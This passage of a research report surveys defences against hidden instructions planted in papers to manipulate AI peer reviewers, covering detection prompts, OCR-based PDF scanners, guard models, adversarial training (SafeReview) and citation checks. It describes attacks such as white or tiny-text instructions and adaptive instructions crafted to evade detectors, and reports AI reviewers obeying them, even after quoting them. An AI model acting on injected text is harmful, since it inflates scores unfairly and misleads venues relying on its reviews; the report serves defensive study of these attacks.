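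In two reviews where GPT-5 was not warned about hidden instructions, it recognised them in only one. In that review, GPT-5 described the hidden text as untrustworthy in its reasoning, and the paper's score stayed at 5. In the other, it mistook the hidden text for the user's request and gave an 8 to a paper that had averaged 5.

### Whether the model then disregards the command

With the defence in place, the average score in Zhou and colleagues' test fell from 10.00 to 7.27, close to the clean average of 7.06. The difference between 7.27 and 7.06 was not statistically significant. But 25 papers still scored more than 1.5 points above their own clean baseline, and 17 scored more than 1.5 points below it. Although these errors largely cancelled out in the average, they disadvantage the 17 papers and honest submissions competing with the 25.

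The model had missed only one instruction, so it must have reported the manipulation in at least 24 of the 25 inflated papers. In one example it quoted the entire instruction and still gave the paper a 10. The reviewers in *BadScientist* similarly doubted a paper's results but scored it high enough for acceptance.

Quoting a hidden command does not remove it from the model's input, so it can still influence the score. Lin and *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) both trace the problem to the model's inability to separate instructions from content. Zhao and colleagues similarly object that a warning in the prompt reaches the model through the same channel as the attack, so the attack can override or dilute it.

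They tested a simpler defence that warned the reviewer to ignore hidden instructions, without asking it to find or quote them. An attack counted as successful if it raised the overall score by at least one point. The warning reduced the success rate from 72% to 68% for GPT-4o and from 95% to 90% for Google's Gemma 3 27B, and left it at 95% for Qwen3 8B. With only 200 samples, reductions this small could be due to chance.

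The same warning lowered the scores of clean papers by 2.80 to 4.05 points, depending on the model. Zhao and colleagues do not state the scale for these figures. If the scale is the total of eight ratings used elsewhere in the study, each rating fell by about a third to half a point on average. If it is a single ten-point rating, the warning would cause many honest papers to be rejected. A venue could offset a uniform drop by lowering its acceptance threshold, but an uneven drop would penalise some honest authors more than others.

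Zhou and colleagues' prompt may have worked better because the model had to find and quote the instruction before giving a score. The comparison is rough, though, because the two teams used different models and attacks.

### Removing the instruction before scoring

A revised version of Zhou and colleagues' paper adds a defence that uses two calls to the model. The first looks for manipulative text and quotes it. The system then deletes the quoted text and the second call scores the cleaned paper, so the defence does not rely on the reviewer to ignore the manipulative text.

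This detector found 88% of the hidden instructions, and 97% when the team added a sentence telling it that it was reviewing for a selective conference. With that sentence, three papers still had inflated scores, presumably the three whose instructions it missed, and no paper was marked down. The combined prompt had left 25 papers with inflated scores and 17 marked down, so separating the two tasks was a large improvement.

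The result also helps explain the 17 low scores. If they came from ordinary variation between reviews, some of the cleaned papers should have received low scores too. More likely, the combined prompt made the model harsher, either because it included an instruction to remain critical or because the model penalised the attempt at manipulation. A venue might think the penalty was deserved, but nobody would have decided to impose it, and the author could not appeal.

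A second call adds little to the cost. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a typical 20-page submission is about 12,000 tokens long, and they list GPT-5's price as $1.25 per million input tokens as of December 2025. Reading a paper once more would therefore cost about 1.5 cents, plus a little for the reply. For the 22,977 papers that AAAI reviewed, the extra reading would cost about $345.

Deletion works only if the detector quotes the whole instruction, since anything it leaves out still reaches the reviewer. One sentence about the detector's role also changed the catch rate by nine percentage points, which is worrying because that sentence contained no information about what to look for. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* warns that a reviewer that resists manipulation in one setting may be vulnerable with another model, prompt or evaluation pipeline. A venue would have to test its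 exact setup and retest it whenever the model or prompt changed.

### Authors who know about the check

Zhou and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on the combined prompt. For each paper, they told a language model that the reviewer could detect manipulation and asked it to write an instruction that would raise the score without being noticed. The model had one attempt per paper and no feedback from the reviewer.

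| | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions detected | 99 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| Average score (clean papers: 7.06) | 7.27 | 8.11 |
| Papers more than 1.5 points above baseline | 25 | 30 |
| Papers more than 1.5 points below baseline | 17 | 1 |

Of the 30 inflated papers, 25 contained instructions that the model had not detected, and nine of those received a perfect 10. The model had reported the instruction in the other five, which were about one in five of the 24 detected cases, compared with roughly one in four in the original test. The model therefore failed to disregard the instructions it detected about as often as before, and the main change was that it detected far fewer of them.

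The defence still limited what the attackers gained. Without it, the original attack had earned every paper a 10. Of the 76 adaptive instructions that escaped detection, 51 did not raise the score by more than 1.5 points. An instruction mild enough to escape notice may often be too mild to have much effect. The warning in the scoring prompt may also have helped.

An author who could test drafts against a similar reviewer would probably get higher scores than this attack did. In the undefended tests, three rounds of feedback raised DeepSeek-Chat's average score to the maximum. Even a modest gain can matter, because on the ICLR scale a 6 is marginally above the acceptance threshold and the next step up, an 8, is a clear accept.

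Zhou and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack against the separate detector, so its 97% catch rate applies only to authors who do not try to evade it. The separate detector looks for much the same signs as the combined prompt, so many of the adaptive instructions would probably get past it too. If it missed one, the reviewer would receive the paper with the instruction intact.

The 95% catch rate in Zhao and colleagues' test of indirect instructions looks more encouraging but isn't conclusive, because the team designed those instructions to differ from known examples, not to get past this particular detector. The catch rate also varied with the style of the instruction, and GPT-4o caught 65% of the instructions in the style it missed most often.

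### False alarms on sound papers

Zhou and colleagues do not report testing either defence on clean papers, so the defences' false-alarm rates are unknown. Zhao and colleagues did test clean papers, but their results range from no false alarms to flagging every paper. They do not explain this contradiction, which might be due to a difference in the model or the prompt.

The 30 clean papers about attacks on machine learning were meant to be a hard test, because they discuss attacks without carrying one out. None triggered a false alarm, but with only 30 papers, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10%. The papers came from ICLR conferences between 2017 and 2023 and covered topics such as altered images and backdoors in models. A paper about prompt injection in peer review would be a harder test, since it may quote hidden instructions in full. Collu and colleagues' paper, for example,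 contains demonstration text that readers can search for.

False alarms would be easier to resolve here than in the search for fabricated research. If 50 of 10,000 submissions contained a hidden instruction, a detector with a 97% catch rate and an 8% false-alarm rate would flag about 48 of them, along with 796 papers without one. Under 6% of its flags would be correct. But the detector quotes the suspicious text, so an editor can look for it on the page and see whether it is hidden. At a minute each, checking all the flags would take about 14 hours, far less than judging whether 796 sets of results are real.

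This advantage disappears if software deletes the quoted text and no person checks the deletion. After a false alarm, the software could remove an example from an honest paper before review. A safer system would keep the original file and show an editor what it proposed to delete.

### How models differ without a defence

Some models resist hidden instructions far better than others, even when the reviewing prompt does not mention such instructions. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 898 papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Each model reviewed every paper with and without the same hidden instruction. The table shows, for seven of the models, how many of the papers that scored below 8 without the instruction scored at least 8 with it.

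| Model | Version date | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 94.1% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 8.0% | 8.1% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 68.6% | 70.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 63.3% | 71.3% | 63.4% |
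| Qwen3.5-9B | March 2026 | 68.2% | 47.4% | 25.0% |

Part of the gap reflects how strictly each model scores. GPT-5.4 gave at least 88% of the clean papers a score below 8, and a paper that starts at 3 needs a larger increase to reach 8 than one that starts at 6. But the gap remains when any increase counts. The hidden instruction raised the scores of 7% to 13% of these papers for GPT-5.4, compared with 74% to 79% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

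Newer models were not always more resistant. OpenAI's models became much more resistant between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, while Google's hardly changed in the 11 months between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The benchmark included only Gemini models from the cheaper Flash lines, so the results may not apply to Google's larger models. The newest models tested date from May 2026, and later ones could easily change the ranking.

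Scores may not capture all of the effect. GPT-5.4 made fewer criticisms of about a third of the papers when the hidden instruction was present, even though it rarely raised their scores. Some of this reduction is presumably ordinary variation between reviews. Fewer criticisms would matter most at a venue such as AAAI, whose AI reviews contain no scores.

A model that resists hidden instructions in one test may not resist them in another. Li and colleagues found that their hidden instruction raised GPT-5-mini's scores for at most about 20% of low-scoring papers. Keuper used a different hidden text and review form on 1,000 ICLR submissions, and the same model's acceptance rate rose from 54% to 100%. Keuper counted a borderline accept as an acceptance, which is a lower bar than a score of 8. That can't explain the whole difference, because at least 46% of Keuper's papers must have received higher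 scores.

Models from the same company can differ just as much. Claude Haiku 4.5 did well in Li and colleagues' benchmark, but Zhao and colleagues' attacks raised the overall score Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave by at least a point for 80% of papers. Zhou and colleagues found GPT-5 fairly resistant, but the instruction that raised the average score it gave by 0.20 points raised the average from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B by 3.54.

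A model can also appear resistant because it is a poor reviewer. In Keuper's test, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 accepted about 5% of papers with or without the hidden text, but 70% of its ratings were not on the scale that the prompt specified, so it was failing to follow the reviewing instructions too. Keuper suggests, as do Zhao and colleagues, that following instructions closely makes a model easier to manipulate. GPT-5.4 is a counterexample, so a capable model need not be vulnerable in this way.

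A venue that runs its own AI reviewer can choose a model that resists hidden instructions, add a separate detector, or train the model to resist them. *SafeReview* (2026) takes the last approach and uses a system-prompt warning as a baseline. A reviewer who privately uploads a paper to a chatbot is unlikely to do any of this. Collu and colleagues call such a reviewer "honest-but-lazy", someone who wants to be fair but relies almost entirely on the chatbot's answer. The outcome then depends largely on how well the chatbot resists hidden instructions.

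## Inspecting files and training models to resist hidden instructions

A venue can also defend against hidden instructions without relying on the reviewing prompt. It can check the file before any model reads it, because hidden text makes the file's text layer differ from the visible page. It can also run a small detector model on the text, or retrain the AI reviewer so that an inserted instruction no longer changes the review. File inspection has done best in tests, where one scanner raised only 3 false alarms on 3,257 real papers, but it can't detect an author who raises the score through wording alone. In its main test, retraining removed roughly half of the extra wrong acceptances that the attacks caused.

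### Comparing the text layer with the page

The simplest scanner reads the PDF's drawing commands and flags text that is white, tiny, marked as invisible or outside the edges of the page. It is fast but needs a separate rule for each way of hiding text. A more general scanner runs OCR on an image of the page and compares the result with the text layer. Anything in the text layer that the OCR did not find is probably hidden, whatever method the author used.

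In an invented example, the text layer of a paragraph reads:

> The samples came from 40 rivers. The library opens at nine on Mondays. We froze them at −20 °C.

The middle sentence is white and one point high, so OCR of the page returns:

> The samples came from 40 rivers. We froze them at −20 *C.

The comparison flags the sentence about the library and a degree sign that the OCR misread. If the scanner ignores differences of a word or two, it reports only the hidden sentence, and an editor can check the page to confirm that nothing is visible there. The comparison detects this sentence even though it is harmless, so to report only likely instructions, the scanner must also test what the text means.

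The scanner in *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) first compares the meaning of each block of text with ten phrases typical of hidden instructions, using a small language model so that near matches count too. If a block matches, the scanner runs OCR on that part of the page and flags the paper when the suspicious words are missing from the image. Running OCR only on matches saves time, and checking the image avoids false alarms on papers that quote such instructions openly. The scanner would not flag the sentence about the library, because it resembles none of the ten phrases.

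Murray's scanner compares lists of words, so it can miss part of an instruction. In the example, "The" and "at" also occur in the visible sentences, so a comparison of the whole paragraph would report the hidden sentence without those words. Murray counts a detection as correct if it overlaps with the hidden instruction. A partial match is enough to alert an editor, but software that deleted only the reported words could leave some of the instruction for the AI reviewer to read.

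A venue could also skip the scan and give the AI reviewer only the OCR text, since image-based OCR dropped all the white and tiny text in Keuper's test. However, OCR makes mistakes with equations and tables. AAAI's AI reviewer had both the PDF and an OCR version, with guidance on when to favour each, but Biswas and colleagues report that survey respondents still complained of these errors. If the OCR tool in such a system works only from the image, comparing the two versions would take little extra work.

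### What scanners caught

Murray first hid instructions in 16 made-up PDFs, using eight different methods, and the scanner found all of them. It also found the instructions in all 113 real documents Murray collected, including CVs, preprints, theses and web pages. It flagged none of the six documents whose instructions were visible.

The collection included 17 of the 18 preprints from Lin's 2025 search. In Zhao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o was given only the text and missed six of 17 preprints from the same search. But the scanner had an advantage because its list contains phrases typical of those preprints. Murray also found most of the other documents by searching the web for well-known phrases. The perfect result is therefore weak evidence of how well the scanner detects instructions in unfamiliar words, which it would dismiss before running any OCR. A venue could drop the phrase list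 and report all hidden text, but it would get more false alarms.

The OCR program Murray used could also read almost-white letters on a white page, which would make hidden text count as visible. Murray's scanner therefore blurs low-contrast areas before it runs OCR.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, ran a much larger test on artificial files. They generated 4,983 one-page documents, such as memos, invoices and lecture handouts, and made 29,322 PDFs from them. A third of the PDFs contained a hidden instruction. The rest were harmless, and many of these were look-alikes, each paired with a file that was made from the same document and contained an instruction. The table shows how well five detectors did on 2,919 files not used in their training. F1 combines the catch rate and precision into one score, where 1 is perfect.

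| Detector | Information it used | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | Extracted text | 0.390 |
| Logistic regression | File structure | 0.502 |
| Fixed rules | Known warning signs | 0.623 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | File structure | 0.651 |
| Hybrid | File structure and extracted text | 0.960 |

The hybrid detector performed best because it used evidence from both the file's structure and its text. Harmless files can have an unusual structure, and honest text can resemble an instruction, but the two seldom occur together. Murray's scanner relies on the same fact.

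A sixth detector, which used only word frequencies, got a perfect score, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian discounted it because the detector had learned to recognise the markers they had put around each hidden instruction for their own records. They removed these markers from the hybrid detector's input. Other synthetic benchmarks may contain similar unnoticed clues.

The hybrid detector did worse on some hiding methods that were absent from its training data. For one of them, it ranked the file with the instruction above its harmless look-alike in 42.4% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Thienpreecha and Subramanian did not test scanned documents or authors who knew about the detector, and their one-page memos are much simpler than a 20-page paper full of figures and equations.

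### What scanners wrongly flagged

Honest files contain hidden or unusual text for several reasons. Authors add figure descriptions for blind readers, which screen-reading software speaks aloud but the page does not show. Chart labels may be tiny, or white on a dark bar, so a rule against white text would flag some labels that anyone can read. Scanning software often lays invisible, searchable text over the picture of each page, and a rule against invisible text would flag every page of such a file. Comparing that text with what a second OCR program reads from the page image would mostly find the same words, except where one of the programs misread them.

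Murray measured false alarms on the 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025. The scanner flagged three, a false-alarm rate of 0.092%, and all three were OCR failures. Two involved letters outside the English alphabet, and the third was a long passage that the authors had deliberately set in very small type. With so few cases the true rate is uncertain but probably below 0.3%.

Murray chose these papers because ICML's organisers had reported hidden instructions in accepted papers, but the scanner found none. The authors may have removed the text from the final versions, or the scanner may have missed it. Murray inspected only the three flagged papers, so the test can't show which explanation is correct.

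The hybrid detector in *CrackedPDFs* missed 2 of 973 files with instructions and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files, a false-alarm rate of 4.0%. Nearly all the false alarms must have been on look-alikes, because when Thienpreecha and Subramanian counted only the files with instructions and their look-alikes, accuracy was 95.9%, or about 80 errors, the same number as in the full test. The detector therefore flagged about 8% of the look-alikes and almost none of the ordinary files. Its false-alarm rate at a conference would depend on how many honest submissions resemble the look-alikes.

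These differences matter at a conference where 50 of 10,000 submissions contain a hidden instruction. At a false-alarm rate of 4.0%, a detector that caught all 50 would also flag about 400 papers with no hidden instruction, so only one flag in nine would be correct. Murray's scanner would wrongly flag about nine papers, so even if it caught only 25 of the 50, nearly three quarters of its flags would be correct.

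The scanner took an average of 68 seconds per ICML paper on a 2021 laptop. At that speed, scanning the 22,977 papers that AAAI reviewed would take about 18 days on one laptop, or less than a day on 20.

A correct flag shows that text is hidden, but not who put it there or why. One preprint that Murray found contained an instruction designed to expose AI-written reviews, not to raise the paper's score. Organisers also add hidden text, as ICML did in 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). A venue should therefore scan the file exactly as the author uploaded it.

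### Who scans submissions

In July 2025, Lin called for technical screening of papers at submission. It is unclear how many venues have introduced it. AAAI says it had safeguards against hidden instructions, and ICML's organisers must have had some way to find the ones they reported in 2025. arXiv uses a detection algorithm, but according to CERN Courier (2026), it detects signs of unchecked LLM output, such as references to papers that don't exist.

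The Taylor & Francis article with a hidden instruction suggests that some journals still don't scan submissions, or don't scan them well. The instruction was in white, one-point text, which even a simple check of colour and size should have caught.

### Review systems that see the page and the text

An AI reviewer that receives both the page image and the text layer could notice when the two don't match. *Beyond Imitation* tested this indirectly by comparing four review systems on 50 rejected papers, mostly ICLR 2025 submissions, before and after inserting manipulative text invisible to human readers. The team's own system, Multi-Layered Review, uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which receives each PDF as both text and images. The other three use OpenAI models.

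One of the four systems gives no scores, so the team also had GPT-4.1 estimate the score implied by the written part of every review. The table gives the average changes on a ten-point scale.

| Review system | Change in the system's own score | Change in the score implied by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Layered Review | +0.26 | +0.70 |
| AgentReview | +0.43 | +1.68 |
| AI Reviewer | +1.32 | +0.72 |
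| LLM-Review | no score | +2.42 |

Multi-Layered Review detected the manipulation in 8 of the 50 papers (16%). It treated most of these cases as serious ethical violations and the others as accidents for the author to correct. The team attributes the detections partly to the images, which did not show the inserted text, and partly to having the model study the paper closely before writing a review. The dedicated scanners had a far higher detection rate, so a venue should not rely on the LLM reviewer to detect such mismatches.

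The small average change for Multi-Layered Review is misleading because the changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.85 points. For example, if the eight detected papers had each lost 3 points, the other 42 would have gained about 0.9 on average. The team concludes that the inserted text strongly influenced all four systems. AgentReview's small change may also be misleading, because the system scores almost every paper between 4 and 6.

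The AI Reviewer's results show the value of keeping the inserted text away from part of the system. The model that combines its several reviews into a final one never receives that text. The team suggests this is one reason the written review changed much less than the score.

### Guard models

A guard model is a small classifier that reads the text before the AI reviewer does and estimates how likely it is to contain an injected instruction. It takes little compute to run, and a venue can use it with any AI reviewer. Meta's PromptGuard, a widely used example, has 86 million parameters, while the models that write reviews have billions.

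A guard model that reads only extracted text can't tell whether the text was visible. In *CrackedPDFs*, PromptGuard caught just 25.2% of the hidden instructions. PromptGuard 2 accepts at most 512 tokens, while a conference paper has around 10,000, so a venue has to split each paper into overlapping segments and flag the paper if any segment looks suspicious. Checking more segments makes a false alarm more likely. If a guard wrongly flagged 1% of segments, and each paper had 25 segments whose errors were independent, it would flag about 22% of papers without hidden instructions.

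### Training a reviewer to give the same review

Retraining teaches the model to write the same review with and without the inserted text, so it does not have to detect anything. *SafeReview* does this by training an attacker model and a reviewer model in turn, so that the reviewer keeps facing new attacks. The reviewer is DeepReviewer-14B, an open model that simulates four referees for each paper. The attacker is Qwen3-4B, a smaller general-purpose model. The training set contained 500 papers from NeurIPS 2024, half accepted and half rejected.

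At the start of each round, the attacker reads a paper and writes several versions of a short text to insert into it. The reviewer scores the paper with and without each version, and the attacker's reward is the increase in the score. Training makes the attacker more likely to write the versions that earned higher rewards.

The updated attacker then writes a new insertion for every paper, and the reviewer reviews each paper with and without it. The review of the clean paper, $y^+$, is preferred, and the review of the manipulated paper, $y^-$, is rejected. Training then makes the reviewer more likely to produce $y^+$ and less likely to produce $y^-$ when given the manipulated paper, $x$.

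The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the reviewer being trained assigns to review $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability it assigned at the start of the round. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, $\beta$ is a constant set to 0.1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the papers.

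At the start of a round, both ratios are 1, so their logarithms are 0. Since $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, the loss for each pair is about 0.69. If training raises the first logarithm to 10 and lowers the second to −10, the expression in the large brackets becomes 0.1 × 20 = 2, $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88, and the loss falls to about 0.13.

The whole cycle ran three times. The training prompts contained no warning about hidden instructions, so the reviewer had to learn the behaviour instead of depending on a reminder.

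This objective rewards consistent reviews, whether or not they are accurate. If the reviewer overrates a clean paper, training teaches it to overrate the manipulated version in the same way. The method therefore does not protect against a fabricated paper whose invented results led the reviewer to overrate it.

### How much the training helped

The team tested the trained reviewer on 1,286 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. It used three attackers: the one from the training loop, a larger model from the same family (Qwen3-8B), and a model from a different family (Llama-3.2-3B). Each cell of the table gives the wrong-accept rate, then the wrong-reject rate. "One round" is a reviewer trained for a single round.

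| Attacker | No defence | One round | SafeReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1% / 45.9% | not applicable | 29.5% / 36.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% / 25.9% | 40.5% / 37.5% | 38.2% / 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.4% / 14.7% | 46.6% / 28.2% | 45.3% / 21.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.6% / 29.5% | 40.6% / 30.4% | 37.0% / 34.4% |

Against Qwen3-4B, training cut the wrong-accept rate by 10.1 points, a little over half of the 18.2 points the attack had added. Most of that improvement came from the first round. Later rounds lowered the rate by another 2.3 points, or about 20 papers, which could be chance. Training also lowered the wrong-reject rate on clean papers by 9.2 points, so it did not make the reviewer harsher on them.

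The wrong-accept rate also depends on how lenient the reviewer is, which changed considerably with training length. The chosen version of SafeReview accepted 47.5% of the manipulated papers, while the conference had accepted about a third. After ten more training steps, SafeReview accepted 31%. A reviewer that accepts fewer papers of every kind will wrongly accept fewer bad ones, even if it is no better at telling good papers from bad.

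Rank correlation avoids this problem because it considers only the order of the papers. If $d$ is the difference between a paper's rank by the AI reviewer's score and its rank by the human scores, then for $n$ papers without ties the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

A correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they have no relation. If humans rank four papers 1, 2, 3, 4 and the model ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, each $d^2$ is 1, so the correlation is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6.

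Under attack from Qwen3-4B, SafeReview's correlation was 0.409 and the undefended reviewer's was 0.354, both of which are low. SafeReview's correlation on clean papers was 0.391. An attack should not improve rankings, so differences of about 0.02 are probably noise. Both reviewers also did little to distinguish good papers from bad. Human reviewers scored accepted papers 1.79 points higher than rejected ones on average, while under attack the gap was 0.48 points for SafeReview and 0.40 for the undefended reviewer.

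Its decisions were correct 62.1% of the time under the Qwen3-4B attack. A reviewer that rejected every paper would have been right about as often, because roughly 62% to 66% of the test papers deserved rejection, depending on the criterion.

### Comparison with a warning, a guard model and SecAlign

*SafeReview* also compares the method with three existing defences: a warning about injected instructions in the system prompt, PromptGuard 2, and SecAlign. SecAlign also uses preference training to make a model ignore injected text, but it was not designed for peer review. The table adds the undefended reviewer under the Qwen3-4B attack.

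| Defence | Wrong-accept rate | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 0.354 |
| Warning in the system prompt | 43.6% | 0.365 |
| SecAlign | 40.5% | 0.343 |
| SafeReview | 38.2% | 0.409 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 10.6% | 0.270 |

The team describes the attacker in this comparison as its strongest, but SafeReview's figures match those from the Qwen3-4B test, and its wrong-accept rate against the larger Qwen3-8B was 45.3%. "Strongest" may refer to the smaller attacker's last training round. The comparison doesn't show how well the warning or PromptGuard 2 would work against Qwen3-8B.

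SecAlign's two figures are identical to those of the reviewer with one round of training. The team may have used the same trained model for both, in which case SecAlign is not a separate baseline.

If the attacker was Qwen3-4B, the warning reduced wrong acceptances by 4.7 points, almost half of SafeReview's 10.1. The warning needs no training and works with any model, so the case for retraining is weaker than it appears from the comparison.

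PromptGuard 2 has by far the lowest wrong-accept rate, but its published wrong-reject rate is 88.1%. The team gave the lowest possible score to any paper the guard flagged. They interpret the results to mean that it flagged nearly every paper, including most of those that deserved acceptance.

Another result casts doubt on this reading. When the team raised PromptGuard 2's probability threshold for flagging a paper from 0.5 to 0.7 and then 0.9, the wrong-reject rate rose from 88.1% to 91.1% and then 93.8%, while the wrong-accept rate fell from 10.6% to 5.4%. A higher threshold means fewer flags, so the reviewer should have accepted more papers and the wrong-reject rate should have fallen.

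The figures make more sense as the guard's own errors. A detector that flags fewer papers raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. On that interpretation, PromptGuard 2 missed about 88% of the manipulated papers, which would fit with its predecessor flagging few hidden instructions in *CrackedPDFs*. It was a poor defence on either interpretation, but a guard that blocks nearly every paper would cause a venue the opposite problem from one that lets nearly every attack through.

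The same part of the study gives the undefended reviewer's correlation under attack as 0.414, not 0.354. The two figures may come from different sets of papers, but if 0.414 is the right baseline, SafeReview did not improve the ranking.

### Limits of the trained reviewer

After training, inserted text still raised SafeReview's average scores by 0.09 to 0.24 points, depending on the paper's quality. The decision changed for 30.4% of borderline papers that deserved rejection. Some of these changes must be ordinary variation between reviews, since the decision also changed for 20.7% of the best papers.

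SafeReview's training loop ends by training the reviewer, so no attacker was trained against the finished version. The team plans to release the model's weights under a research licence. This would let others check the results, but anyone with the weights could also train a new attacker against the model.

Venues that use closed models can't retrain them in this way. The attacks also worked on such models, although the attacker had never trained against them. On 300 papers, the wrong-accept rate rose from 24.5% to 86.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 32.7% to 51.6% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 had been among the most resistant models in the *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* benchmark, which used one fixed instruction. A model that resists a standard instruction may therefore still be vulnerable to one optimised for each paper.

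The attacks left one sign that a venue could look for without reading the text. The four simulated referees' scores normally had an average standard deviation of 0.88 points. In 140 manipulated papers the average fell to 0.09, and in most cases all four referees gave the same score, nearly always a 6. An unusual number of unanimous scores just above the acceptance threshold might therefore justify a closer look. But SafeReview's defence had succeeded on these papers, so the pattern may be weaker elsewhere, and honest papers sometimes receive unanimous scores too.

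### Manipulation through wording alone

*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording only the abstract can raise AI reviewers' scores, and that such rewording is hard to tell from ordinary editing.

File inspection can't catch a reworded abstract because the text is printed on the page in normal type. The text layer matches the OCR text, and nothing is white, tiny or outside the page. There is also no command for a guard model to recognise. An earlier draft might show that the wording had changed, but venues seldom have one, and authors revise their abstracts for legitimate reasons.

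Training an AI reviewer to give the same score to differently worded versions of a paper might help in principle. However, SafeReview's training pairs contained inserted instructions, and its team says it did not test subtler changes of wording. Such training would also have to distinguish wording that only sounds better from wording that explains the work better, because a reviewer should be able to reward a clearer paper. A venue could instead withhold the abstract from the AI reviewer, but authors could then reword the introduction.

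## Checking citations against bibliographic databases

A citation refers to something outside the manuscript, so a venue can check it without relying on the author's file or wording. Looking a reference up in a database is a good way to confirm that the cited work exists, but a much weaker way to show that it doesn't, because databases have gaps and programs misread reference lists. In tests on references from real documents, dedicated checkers caught from about half to nearly all of the faulty references, but also wrongly flagged 5% to 75% of the sound ones.

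### What a lookup can settle

A citation can be faulty in four ways. The cited work may not exist, or the reference may get its title, authors, venue or year wrong. The work may not support the claim it is cited for, or the journal may have retracted it.

A cited work almost certainly exists if a database has a matching record. Without one, the citation may be invented, or the work may be a book chapter, technical report or very recent preprint that the database lacks. ICLR (2026) reports that its checker flagged real papers with non-English titles because authors had translated the titles. More rarely, a database lists a work that does not exist. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent paper that at least two published papers had cited.

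Once a lookup has found the correct record, it can show whether a citation's details are right. The checker needs to compare all the main fields, because a working link is weak evidence that a citation is real. *CiteCheck* (2026) describes invented citations that contain a valid arXiv link to an unrelated paper. Journals and conferences must also decide how much mismatch to tolerate, since the preprint and the published version of one paper often differ in year and venue.

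A bibliographic record doesn't include a work's contents, so it can't establish whether the work supports a claim. *RefVerifier* (2026) presents a tool that extracts each cited claim, looks for an open-access copy of the cited work, finds the relevant passage and proposes a verdict, which the reviewer can reject. The tool presumably can't help when the work is behind a paywall. The same paper mentions an unsupported claim about muscle damage that spread through a network of 242 papers. A database lookup would have found nothing wrong with citations to any of them.

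A retracted paper usually keeps its database record, so a check that only confirms a cited paper exists will not flag it. A lookup can detect the retraction only if the database records retractions and the checker reads that field. An editor would still have to see why the author cited the paper, because a study of research misconduct may cite retracted work on purpose.

### Asking a model to spot invented citations

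An AI reviewer that can't search must rely on what it retained from training. It may recognise a famous paper, and it can notice a placeholder author or a date in the future. For an obscure or recent reference, it can judge only whether the title, authors and venue look plausible together.

Invented citations usually look plausible because language models produce them by combining familiar names, topics and venues. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that models without web search invented biomedical references in 10.2% to 98.4% of responses, depending on the model. The figure for the five models released in 2026 was 35.3%. The invented references generally differed from the fake ones already in the literature, so a list of known fakes would be little use as a defence.

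*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well models recognise faulty references when that is their only task. The main test had 1,119 references, of which 54% were invented or had false details. Most of the faulty ones were artificial, made by altering real references or asking a model to invent new ones. The table shows seven of the results.

| Model | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
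|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% |

The two Claude models did better than seems possible from judging plausibility alone. But nearly all the genuine references were to papers from major machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023, which the models may have remembered. When Kim and colleagues used papers from 2024 and 2025 instead, GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9%. The Claude models' rates hardly changed, perhaps because their training data were more recent. Almost every model had the most trouble detecting swapped author lists and titles that were wrong by a word or two, since detecting them requires exact knowledge of the real paper.

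In a smaller test with four versions of the prompt, the wording alone changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, so a venue would also have to test its exact prompt.

Database searches helped GPT-5.1 catch more faulty references, but it still flagged nearly half of the genuine ones. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv each lack many real papers, so absence from one of them is weak evidence that a reference is faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the same mistake. When Kim and colleagues gave it their lookup program, bibtex-updater, its false-alarm rate rose to 43.1%, about 3.4 times its rate without lookups in the same round of tests.

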